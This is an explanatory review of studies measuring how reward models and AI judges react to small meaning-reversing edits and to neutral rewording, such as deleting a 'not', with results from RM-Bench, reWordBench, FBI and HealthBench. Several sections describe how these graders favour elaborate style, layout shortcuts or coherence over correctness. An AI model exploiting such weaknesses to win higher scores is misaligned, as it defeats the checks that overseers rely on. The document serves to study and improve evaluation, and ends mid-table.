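Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine accuracies. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of prompts for which the correct answer in style $i$ outscores the wrong answer in style $j$, with the styles numbered 1 to 3 from plainest to most elaborate. Then

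$$\text{easy} = \frac{a_{21}+a_{31}+a_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{normal} = \frac{a_{11}+a_{22}+a_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{a_{12}+a_{13}+a_{23}}{3}.$$

On easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on hard ones the wrong answer does.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
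| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and the Skywork model had the best average. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate of the two, this model scored it higher slightly more than half the time (a hard accuracy of 46.6%).

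A rough calculation separates the effect of correctness from that of style. Suppose correctness gives an answer an average advantage of $t$, a more elaborate style adds $s$, and individual margins are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 1. Easy accuracy is then $\Phi(t+s)$ and hard accuracy is $\Phi(t-s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Skywork model's results give $t = 0.57$ and $s = 0.66$, so style counted for slightly more than correctness. These values predict an accuracy of 72% when the styles match, close to the measured 74.7%. For SOLAR, $t$ is 0.35 and $s$ is −0.16. It had the best hard accuracy in the table because it slightly favoured plain answers, even though it was worse than the Skywork model at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

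The Skywork model's average also varied widely by domain: 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. A refusal looks nothing like harmful instructions, so the safety result is weak evidence of sensitivity to small edits. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should have kept style out of the correctness score. Yet its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in safety, and they overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

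### Scores since 2024

Average scores on RM-Bench have risen a long way. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same developer and number of parameters as the 2024 leader it succeeds. Its accuracy on the hard comparisons must be at least 78.4%, the score that would produce this average if it got every easy and normal comparison right. Size explains little of the gain, since INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which is almost nine times larger, averages 75.4%.

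An elaborate style can still mislead a recent AI judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of text, on 500 RM-Bench prompts. When the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. Across 4,850 judgments from other benchmarks, it trailed by only 1.7 points.

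The *Skill-RM* averages combine chat with mathematics, code and safety, so they do not measure performance on one-word changes separately. RM-Bench has also been public since 2024, so developers have had two years to choose training data and methods that do well on it. Current reward models are probably still better at detecting subtle errors than those of 2024, because the gain is large, but their error rate on an edit like "superposition" to "entanglement" could be well above or below the average.

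### Coherence and correctness

Tests on pairs of mathematics solutions may overstate how well a reward model would handle advice whose meaning has been reversed. A wrong step in a solution usually conflicts with the steps around it, so a reward model can lower the score for the inconsistency without solving the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that reward models for mathematics work largely this way.

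They changed the question and kept the solution, or kept the question and removed parts of the solution. For 32 solutions to every question, they recorded $|r - r^*|$, the absolute difference between the old score and the new one, after each change. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed the scores much more, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where it had the largest effect of the three changes to the question. Among the cuts to the solution, leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

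The researchers then used the reward models to choose among several solutions to each problem, a method called best-of-N. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. A 7B Qwen model specialised in mathematics generated 16 solutions per problem, and a general 1B Llama model generated 8.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen solutions | Llama solutions |
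|---|---:|---:|
| No selection, one solution per problem | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 64.7% | 24.0% |

Removing the question reduced the 3-point gain from selection by 0.2 points for the Qwen solutions and the 10.4-point gain by 3.0 points for the Llama solutions, a more substantial loss. Pairing each solution with the wrong question removed almost all of the gain for the Qwen solutions and made the Llama result slightly worse than no selection, so the question does affect these reward models' scores when it conflicts with the solution.

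Xu and colleagues conclude that the models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. Part of the result has a less damaging explanation. In their example, the question is how many divisors 196 has, and the solution begins by restating it. Deleting the question therefore removes almost no information, and a careful human marker could also grade the solution without it.

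Either way, the results suggest that reversed answers would be hardest to detect when they are consistent throughout. "You should take sildenafil while you use nitroglycerin" is grammatical, answers the question and contradicts nothing around it, so a reward model that mainly checked coherence would probably not lower its score. If an edit reversed only one sentence of a longer answer, the same model could penalise the contradiction with the rest. The more thorough and more dangerous reversal could therefore score higher. This inference extends results on mathematics to advice, and the experiment included no reversed answers.

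More recent evidence on step-level reward models, which score each step of a solution, is mixed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that rephrasing barely affected the scores of two such models, while changes to the reasoning lowered scores sharply for some solutions and hardly at all for others.

### Asking for the worst instead of the best

Changing one word of a question can reverse which answers are good. Shen and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar instructions, and Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the models' vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. One model ranked "LOVE" near the top, and another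 from the same developer favored "freedom".

The researchers then repeated the exercise with "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and compared the results using lists of words that human experts had rated as positive or negative to varying degrees. Positive words scored higher when the question asked for the best thing, and negative words scored higher when it asked for the worst. The reward models' scores therefore changed in the right direction when "best" was replaced with "worst".

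The rankings only partly reversed between the two questions. Plotted against each other, the scores form a funnel. Many tokens score badly on both questions, some score well on one and badly on the other, and a few score well on both. A complete reversal would have been a mistake, because a fragment of computer code is a poor answer to either question. High scores on both are also reasonable for noncommittal answers such as "depends". They are harder to justify for "sonder", an obscure coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, which is not an obvious answer to what the worst thing ever is.

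The adjustment was also uneven. For the "best" question, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. For the "worst" question, only five distinguished more sharply among negative words. Common words also tended to get higher scores. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this effect was statistically significant in eight models for "worst" but only two for "best".

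These results are better than the mathematics study might suggest, since a single word in the question changed the scores sensibly. But that word determined the whole task, and the answers had no style, length or surrounding argument that could also affect the scores. A "not" in the middle of a long answer affects the rest of the text much less.

### Reactions to neutral edits

A reward model can also fail by reacting to changes that don't affect the meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs on which the best reward models scored 95% or more. Some changes were mechanical, such as putting spaces around punctuation marks. Others imitated ordinary variation, with paraphrases and typing errors. A few were specific to one subject, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct Python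 program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

The clearest result comes from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore pick the right solution from its layout alone. When the researchers swapped the two layouts, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The mathematics was unchanged, so the original score had overstated the model's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The problem was widespread. Of the seven conventional reward models in the study, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes.

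Some of these changes may alter the meaning. One deletes a random word from the prompt and a random word from the answer. The correct sildenafil answer has nine words, so this edit would remove "not" one time in nine. The researchers discarded results that a separate program scored as too different from the original, but a sentence and its negation can easily pass that kind of check. They acknowledge that their more natural changes may not always preserve meaning. If an edit reverses the answer's meaning, the reward model's preference should change, but the benchmark would count that change as an error.

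Their remedy is to train the reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For an answer $y$ with a human rating $q$ and a machine-written paraphrase $\tilde y$, they minimised

$$L = \big(r(x,y) - q\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating. The second, a regularisation term, penalises any difference between the two versions. The weight of this penalty is $\alpha$, which is set to 10. The table compares the resulting model with one trained in the standard way, before and after the changes to the text.

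| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Regularised, original text | Regularised, changed text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Regularisation roughly halved the loss of accuracy on the two chat sets. It also helped with other kinds of change, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. But accuracy on the original text fell in every category, including by more than four points on Chat Hard, the set with the subtlest differences between answers. Wu and colleagues regard the original accuracy as inflated by shortcuts like the boxed answers, so some of this decline may be the loss of those shortcuts. The model may also have become less sensitive to changes of meaning. The second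 term trains it to ignore small changes in wording, and a small change can reverse an answer's meaning. If the program that writes the paraphrases ever drops a "not", the model learns to overlook the reversal. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it tested only changes that were supposed to be harmless.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, added a statistical test for whether a neutral edit has a systematic effect. Instead of counting changed preferences, they calculated the probability that a reward model assigns to the better answer, $\sigma(\text{margin})$, before and after an edit. Let $\Delta_i$ be the drop in that probability for pair $i$. If the edit had no systematic effect, each $\Delta_i$ would be as likely to be negative as positive. So they flipped the signs at random $B$ times, recalculated the test statistic each time, and counted the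 $c$ cases in which it was at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1},$$

and the effect size is the mean of the $\Delta_i$ divided by their standard deviation. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests, since anyone who runs enough of them will find some significant results by chance.

One study applied ten kinds of edit to the chat pairs in RM-Bench and tested 26 reward models. Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered confidence in the better answer for 20 of them. The effect was largest (0.449) for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 92.8% on RM-Bench in the *Skill-RM* comparison. A model can therefore be accurate on subtle errors and still react strongly to synonyms. This effect size depends on both the size and the consistency of the drop, so 0.449 could come from a small drop in nearly every pair. Some synonyms also change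 the meaning slightly, which would justify part of the reaction.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which reward models give clearly different scores to equally good answers. Its solution is to group nearby scores together. For every reward model tested, this improved the average of two measures, which were how well the model separates good answers from bad ones and how well it avoids separating answers of equal quality. But grouping could make reversals harder to detect. The scores of the two answers about Schrödinger's cat differed by 0.01 points, and a grouping coarse enough to remove meaningless differences would probably have given both answers the same score.

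### Planted errors and negation in 2026

Tests published in 2026 come closer to real answers by hiding one error in a long text. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted a single factual or safety error at different positions in answers of different lengths. The error's position affected how often both reward models and AI judges preferred the clean answer. Length also affected the AI judges, whereas reward models performed well on longer texts. Pair accuracy on one-sentence answers may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model would catch the same edit several pages into a report.

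On long mathematics solutions in the same study, most reward models identified the correct one about 70% of the time, while the best AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 90.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning. An AI judge can work through a problem before giving its verdict, while a conventional reward model must give a score without writing anything out. The correct and incorrect solutions were separate attempts, as in RM-Bench, so they differ in much more than one planted error.

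AI judges also had trouble with small errors in formal proofs, which are written in a language that a computer can check. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) contains 250 pairs of proofs with five kinds of inserted error, one of which changes the proof only minimally. Its breakdown by error type covers only language models, not conventional reward models. When these models assessed each proof separately, none got more than 54% of the minimal variations right. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% and GPT-5.2 scored 40%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and developers can run a proof checker instead of relying on a score.

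RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, does not isolate small changes of meaning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes the benchmark's main task as choosing the best of four answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses it alongside RM-Bench, but describes only RM-Bench as testing sensitivity to subtle differences. Because the answers in RewardBench 2 come from several language models, they differ in style, length and content at once. A high score is good evidence that a reward model can choose among ordinary answers, but not that it would notice a small edit such as a deleted "not".

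No known test of current reward models adds and removes negations across many subjects, balances true and false statements, and includes neutral edits as a control. The closest recent evidence is about models that write answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, prompts with and without a negation that called for a different answer. The models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Developers build reward models from language models like these, so the weakness could carry over. But training on preferences might reduce it, and a model that ignores a negation in a prompt when writing may still give a reversed answer a lower score.

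## Tests of AI judges on edited answers

The FBI benchmark, by Doddapaneni and colleagues, tests AI judges on 22 types of edit, one of which replaces a fact in an answer with its negation. This is close to deleting a "not". The results are from 2024, and developers have since replaced the judges tested, but no later test seems to isolate negated facts in ordinary answers as cleanly.

### How FBI tested its judges

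The researchers took most of their prompts from public test sets and wrote another 200 themselves. GPT-4 Turbo produced the original answers and the edited copies. Seventeen graduate students compared each copy with its original and corrected faulty edits. Of the 2,400 edited answers, 1,884 deserve a lower score than the original and the other 516 have neutral edits.

The five judges were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically for grading. Only GPT-4 Turbo was tested with every prompt. Some prompts asked only for a score, and others also asked for an explanation. Some added a rubric that described in general terms what each grade means, or named a criterion, which for factual questions was whether the answer contained made-up content. In pairwise comparisons, the judge saw the original and edited answers in both orders,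 and the researchers counted a miss unless it chose the original both times.

The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's results on the 91 answers with a negated fact and on neutral edits. For single answers, the last column is the share of neutral edits that changed the score. For pairs, it is the share for which the judge did not rate the two answers equal.

| Format and prompt | Reversals missed | Neutral edits that had an effect |
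|---|---:|---:|
| Single answer, score only | 57% | 17% |
| Single answer, with explanation | 46% | 29% |
| Single answer, with rubric | 65% | 4% |
| Single answer, with named criterion | 65% | 4% |
| Single answer, with criterion and rubric | 69% | 3% |
| Pair, verdict only | 40% | 7% |
| Pair, with explanation | 57% | 26% |
| Pair, with rules | 65% | 26% |
| Pair, with named criterion | 33% | 29% |
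| Pair, with criterion and rules | 27% | 28% |

Asking the judge for an explanation reduced its misses on single answers from 52 to 42, though the difference could be chance in a set this small. The judge had 63 misses when given a criterion and rubric, and the gap between 42 and 63 is probably too large to be chance. More detailed instructions seem to have made the judge worse.

The neutral edits suggest that the rubric made GPT-4 Turbo's scores steadier after every kind of edit, without making it worse at telling harmful edits from neutral ones. With an explanation, it lowered its score for 53% of the reversed answers and changed its score for 29% of the neutral ones, a difference of 24 percentage points. With a rubric, the figures were 35% and 4%, a difference of 31 points. This comparison is rough, because the neutral edits come from all kinds of question and many paraphrase the whole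 answer, which is a much bigger change than negating one fact.

The other judges missed more reversals. When they graded single answers with an explanation, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to penalise 65% of the reversals and Claude 3 Opus 81%. Llama 3 70B missed 88% of the reversals for which it returned a usable grade. GPT-4 Turbo may have been at a disadvantage because it was grading text it had written, and a judge that favours its own style could give both versions a high mark.

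### Reversals compared with other errors

In FBI, even the best judges missed more than half of the errors on average. GPT-4 Turbo's miss rates, for example, differed widely between types of edit.

| Edit | Single, score only | Single, with explanation | Single, criterion and rubric | Pair, criterion and rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong calculation | 19% | 23% | 35% | 27% |
| Negated fact | 57% | 46% | 69% | 27% |
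| Wrong name | 67% | 51% | 69% | 28% |
| Wrong number | 70% | 59% | 80% | 40% |
| Missing fact | 94% | 64% | 99% | 87% |
| Spelling error | 89% | 80% | 93% | 93% |

Judges caught negated facts more often than wrong numbers in every column, and far more often than missing facts. Missed spelling mistakes (last row) matter less than the other misses, because a judge can ignore spelling and still evaluate answers reasonably well.

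Arithmetic errors were the easiest for a judge grading single answers to catch, probably because it can redo "2 + 3 = 6" without knowing the subject. Another result complicates this explanation. In 97 answers, the edit changed only the final result, so it contradicted the correct solution left in place. GPT-4 Turbo still missed 44% of these errors, whether it gave only a score or also an explanation. A judge may therefore not deduct points for a reversed sentence, even when it contradicts the text around it.

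### Side-by-side comparison and reference answers

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo never preferred a reversed answer in both orders of presentation with any of the five prompts. Most of its misses occurred because its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. With the prompt that asked for an explanation, the verdict changed in 48 of 90 usable comparisons, and the judge called the answers equally good in only three.

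With the simplest pairwise prompt, the judge chose the original in 60% of the pairs with a negated fact. It declared 93% of the neutral pairs equal, so it can have chosen the original in at most 7% of them. The difference is at least 53 points, compared with 24 to 31 when it graded answers one at a time. The reversal was thus considerably easier to detect by direct comparison, which ordinary grading doesn't offer.

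Giving the judge a reference answer may help less than the miss rate of zero recorded by Doddapaneni and colleagues suggests. GPT-4 Turbo gave none of the 91 reversed answers a perfect 10 when it had the original as a reference, and in this format they counted only a perfect score as a miss. Eleven of the reversed answers still got a 9 and four got an 8, while the other 76 scored lower. The judge also withheld a perfect score from 37% of the neutral edits.

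Llama 3 70B's scores show how much the rule can favor a strict grader. It also gave no reversed answer a 10, but it gave 37 of them a 9, and it gave a 10 to only 13% of the neutral edits. Prometheus 2 was too lenient with reversed answers. With a rubric specific to the task, it gave full marks to 57% of them and to only 38% of the neutral edits, even though it was given the correct answer.

The judge also has to use the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers swapped the reference answers for different ones and found that judges often graded from what they had learned in training instead. The swaps are artificial, and ignoring a false reference might be sensible in practice. Still, a judge that favors its training over the reference will be least reliable on facts it learned wrongly or that have changed since it was trained, which is where a reference should help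 most.

### Rubrics and coarse scales

FBI's rubric prompts used grades from 1 to 3. If an edit negates one of an answer's eleven statements, the judge must either still grade the answer as good or drop it halfway down the scale. It may well still grade the answer as good, since most of it is correct. Doddapaneni and colleagues widened the scale to 1–5 and found a slight improvement, so coarse grades explain some of the misses, though apparently not many.

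Wider scales lose much of their advantage if judges use only the top scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the better answer in a pair nearly always got a high score, often above 8 out of 10, while the worse one scored only slightly lower. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B scored the better answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. When a judge graded the same answer ten times, at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most common one, so a one-point drop after an edit can be noise.

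Rubrics written for a particular question have another weakness, because the judge checks only what the criteria mention. Farrow and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each, and scored both versions. The most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the result was close to guessing.

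The researchers regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs with two more capable models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties remained the most common outcome. In a separate experiment, they removed the criteria that checked specific facts from a set of detailed rubrics, and the share of ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Rubrics probably catch plain reversals at a higher rate than these averages. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics often covered wrong treatments and advice to wait when a patient needs care, the two error types in their list most like reversed advice. Rubrics more often missed wrong doses and thresholds, because few rubric writers think of every number in advance. Farrow and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sharma, *RubricRobustness*, in which HealthBench scores changed a lot when sentences were negated and far less when irrelevant text was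 added. So a rubric can catch a reversal very well if one of its criteria covers the reversed sentence.

The wording of the instructions matters less when the verdict is a simple yes or no. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted single errors in records of AI agents working with patient files and had six open models flag the unsafe records. When the errors left the agent's final answer unchanged, judges shown the whole record flagged faulty records more often than correct ones by 80 percentage points with a general instruction, 81 when told to go step by step, and 83 with a safety checklist.

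### Errors that judges mention but do not penalise

A judge can describe an error in its explanation and still give full marks. To find such cases, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo check whether the explanations that came with unchanged scores mentioned any mistake. For the negated facts, the number of cases found depended heavily on the prompt.

| Prompt | Unpenalised reversals | Explanation mentioned an error |
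|---|---:|---:|
| With explanation | 42 | 6 |
| With rubric | 59 | 6 |
| With named criterion | 59 | 23 |
| With criterion and rubric | 63 | 12 |

Naming a criterion evidently drew the judge's attention to false statements, but often did not change the grade. If the 23 mentions counted as detections, the miss rate with a named criterion would fall from 65% to 40%. These counts are uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo was looking for any mistake, and some explanations may have complained about something other than the negated fact. Even so, most of the unpenalised reversals went unmentioned under every prompt, so reading the explanations recovers only some of the missed errors.

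Judges newer than those of 2024 are still lenient in this way. In *RealMath-Eval*, Gemini 3 Pro graded 224 solutions by high-school students and differed from the expert grade by two points or more on 64 of them. In 26 of these cases, the disagreement was about how serious an error was. Typically, the student had made a calculation mistake and the judge gave partial credit for later steps, while the human grader followed the marking scheme and gave none.

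A judge can also lower a score without having found the actual error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. Gemma caught 76% of the faults if any complaint counted, but only 24% if it had to name the outdated clause and say it was no longer valid. The rates for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were 62% and 33%. Both models also complained about many correct answers. The figures under the stricter rule are approximate, because that rule is hard to apply and the scoring program agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

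*RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations in which one conversation had a planted flaw. Judges got credit only if they chose the better conversation, located the bad turn and named the type of flaw. Weaker judges often chose correctly but named the wrong type. Some of these failures are disputes about labels. For example, gpt-oss-20b labelled an unnecessary refusal as evasion, which is defensible. A wrong label with a right verdict does no harm in training, because only the score is used. It is more worrying in a minimal pair, because a judge that lowers its score for the wrong reason may not do so on the next pair.

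### Five levels of damage

Most tests check whether a judge notices one error. Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores keep falling as errors accumulate, in a paper published in September 2026 with experiments from 2025. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer from Wikipedia, and produced five versions of every answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase. Each of the other four had more false details than the one before, and only about a fifth of the facts in the last version were still right.

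A program first marked the phrases with factual content. It left out grammatical subjects and any phrase that shared a word with the question, since changing those could make the answer absurd or irrelevant. A language model ranked the remaining phrases by importance, and the program spread them over the four levels so that each step changed both major and minor details. The language model then replaced the phrases with plausible falsehoods.

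The blind check against human experts covered 20 of the questions, and most comparisons showed no clear preference. The researchers scored a preference for the machine's version as +1, a preference for the expert's as −1 and everything else as 0. They had decided beforehand that the machine would pass if the average was reliably above −0.1. The average was 0.125, with a lower bound of 0.025.

Six open models then graded all 500 answers from 1 to 5 with a reference answer. The alternative was to split the answer into separate claims and check each one. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, has a measure that does this with GPT-4o mini. It calculates the precision $P$, the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and the recall $R$, the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports. The score is

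$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The researchers also built a cheaper version, in which an open model does the splitting and a small classifier predicts whether one text supports another. The table shows how each method's scores correlated with the level of damage, where −1 would be perfect. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures only how consistently more damaged answers rank lower.

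| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Separate claims (RAGAS) | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Separate claims and classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
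| Separate claims and classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

Llama 3.3 70B did better when it only split answers into claims for a classifier to check than when it judged the answers itself. The difference in scoring may explain why. If an answer makes five claims and an edit falsifies one, precision and recall both fall to 0.8, and so does the score. A second false claim lowers it to 0.6. The judges' rubric is less precise, since it gives a 2 to answers with "multiple factual inaccuracies", which could mean two errors or six. Splitting also lets the classifier consider one short claim at a time, so there is less correct text around a false detail to obscure it.

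However, the comparison favours methods that count, because the level of damage is the number of altered details. For example, one question is who the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged versions of the answer get dates and other details wrong but still correctly name the British, while the worst version has the colonies leaving Spanish rule. A human marker might reasonably give the first three versions similar grades and the last a much lower one, and those grades would correlate poorly with the five levels.

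Weighting every claim equally is a serious limitation for reversed advice. If an answer about sildenafil makes ten claims and an edit reverses only the warning about nitroglycerin, counting claims would lower the score from 1 to 0.9, the same drop as for a wrong approval date. The method reliably detects the reversal but lowers the score far too little, unless someone gives the important claims more weight. The test contains few such reversals because the program avoided phrases that repeated the question's words, and those phrases often state the main claim.

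A checker can also test claims by searching for evidence instead of using a reference answer. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs in which their rubrics had given both answers the same score. The search-based checker selected the inserted error for checking in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. But it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors.

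### Reasoning judges and newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun FBI's negated facts on the judges of 2026. The closest newer test uses mathematics. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 worked solutions in which human labelers had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step in the middle so that it no longer followed from the previous ones. For example, "add 19x" could become "subtract 19x". The judges were three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, the last of which was trained to reason at length before it answers.

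In the easier task, the judge received the solution up to the step in question and decided whether that step followed. In the harder task, it received the complete solution and had to find the bad step, if there was one.

| Judge | Bad steps flagged | Good steps flagged | Flawed solutions flagged | Flawless solutions flagged | Bad step located |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
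| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges missed between 5% and 17% of the errors when they were told which step to examine. The large apparent improvement over GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 results may partly reflect the type of task, since a mathematical step can be checked against the lines above it, and GPT-4 Turbo also did best on calculations. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors but also objected to nearly three in ten correct steps, so o4-mini was the best overall at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

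The judges were much less reliable when they had to search the whole solution. They still flagged about nine in ten flawed solutions, but they also flagged 40% to 55% of the flawless ones. o4-mini flagged flawed solutions at a rate 54 percentage points higher than flawless ones, down from 82 in the easier task. Judging an ordinary answer is more like the harder task, since nobody tells the judge which sentence might be wrong.

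Detection also depended on the kind of edit. In the easier task, o4-mini caught 94.9% of changed operators, such as plus for minus, and 93.1% of changed numbers, but only 81.1% of the 37 steps with more extensive rewording. The errors it missed contained fewer mathematical symbols and more ordinary language, and in explaining why it accepted them, it tended to affirm that the step followed without checking it. Advice about medicines or contracts consists almost entirely of ordinary language, so the rates for symbolic steps probably overstate how many errors a judge would catch there.

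Results were much worse when the grading criterion was reversed instead of the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), not to be confused with the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, researchers sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations and used Mistral-7B to turn a criterion into its opposite. The answer stayed the same, so the verdict should have flipped, but it did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. A judge that reads the criterion this loosely could also miss a "not" in the answer, but it might equally be ignoring the criterion and grading the answer's general quality.

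Developers can now run such checks themselves with the *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which generates answers with reversed meaning, as well as paraphrases and layout changes that should not affect the score. Researchers have applied similar checks to safety graders.

Judges have clearly improved at finding errors they can verify by working through the text. How much they have improved at catching a negated fact in prose, which requires knowledge of the fact, is much less certain. The strongest models of late 2026 have far more factual knowledge than GPT-4 Turbo had and would very likely miss fewer than 46% of FBI's reversals, but their actual miss rate and their rate of false alarms on neutral edits are unknown.

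### From planted errors to natural ones

A planted edit measures the chance that a judge reacts to one known change. To estimate how many natural errors it would miss, a researcher also needs to know which errors models make. If $w_k$ is the share of natural errors of type $k$ and $m_k$ is the miss rate for that type, the overall rate is

$$m = \sum_k w_k m_k.$$

When it gave an explanation, GPT-4 Turbo missed 46% of negated facts and 64% of omitted facts. At those rates, it would miss about 62% of a model's errors if 90% were omissions and the rest negations, and about 48% if the proportions were swapped. FBI's average depends on how many edits of each type the researchers made, so it may not match the miss rate on any model's real output.

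Natural errors also differ from planted ones of the same type. *RealMath-Eval* compared the students' solutions with 224 written by language models imitating students. The models made their mistakes while writing, and the solutions were not edited afterward. Experts graded both sets, and the table shows how often each judge's grade differed from theirs by two points or more.

| Judge | Written by models | Written by students |
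|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Two human graders never differed by that much on the 50 student solutions they both marked. Every judge did better on text written by models, which is encouraging for anyone using judges to grade models. But tests like FBI, where a language model also wrote the errors, may overstate how well a judge will grade people. Similarly, most automatic metrics did worse on BUMP, where human annotators wrote the errors, than on summaries with models' own mistakes.

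Errors are usually rarer in practice than in tests, so a larger share of a judge's flags will be false alarms. In the easier of Mittal and Arike's tasks, o4-mini flagged 92.0% of bad steps and 10.4% of good ones. If half of all steps were bad, about 90% of its flags would be correct. If one step in a hundred were bad, it would flag about 10.3 good steps for every 0.92 bad ones, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct. If reversals were equally rare in ordinary answers, a judge with the same rates would catch most of them but raise about eleven false alarms for each one it caught.

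## Tests of graders that check safety and rules

An AI judge that checks safety or compliance usually returns a yes or a no instead of a grade. It decides whether a chatbot refused a dangerous request, or whether an agent followed its instructions. The correct verdict can depend on one word, such as the "not" in "I will not delete the backups". A judge that grades from 1 to 10 can detect a reversal and still take off too few points, but a yes-or-no judge can't give a partial penalty.

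The rule may also contain a "not", and the correct verdict depends on both texts.

| Criterion | Answer withholds the password | Answer reveals the password |
|---|---|---|
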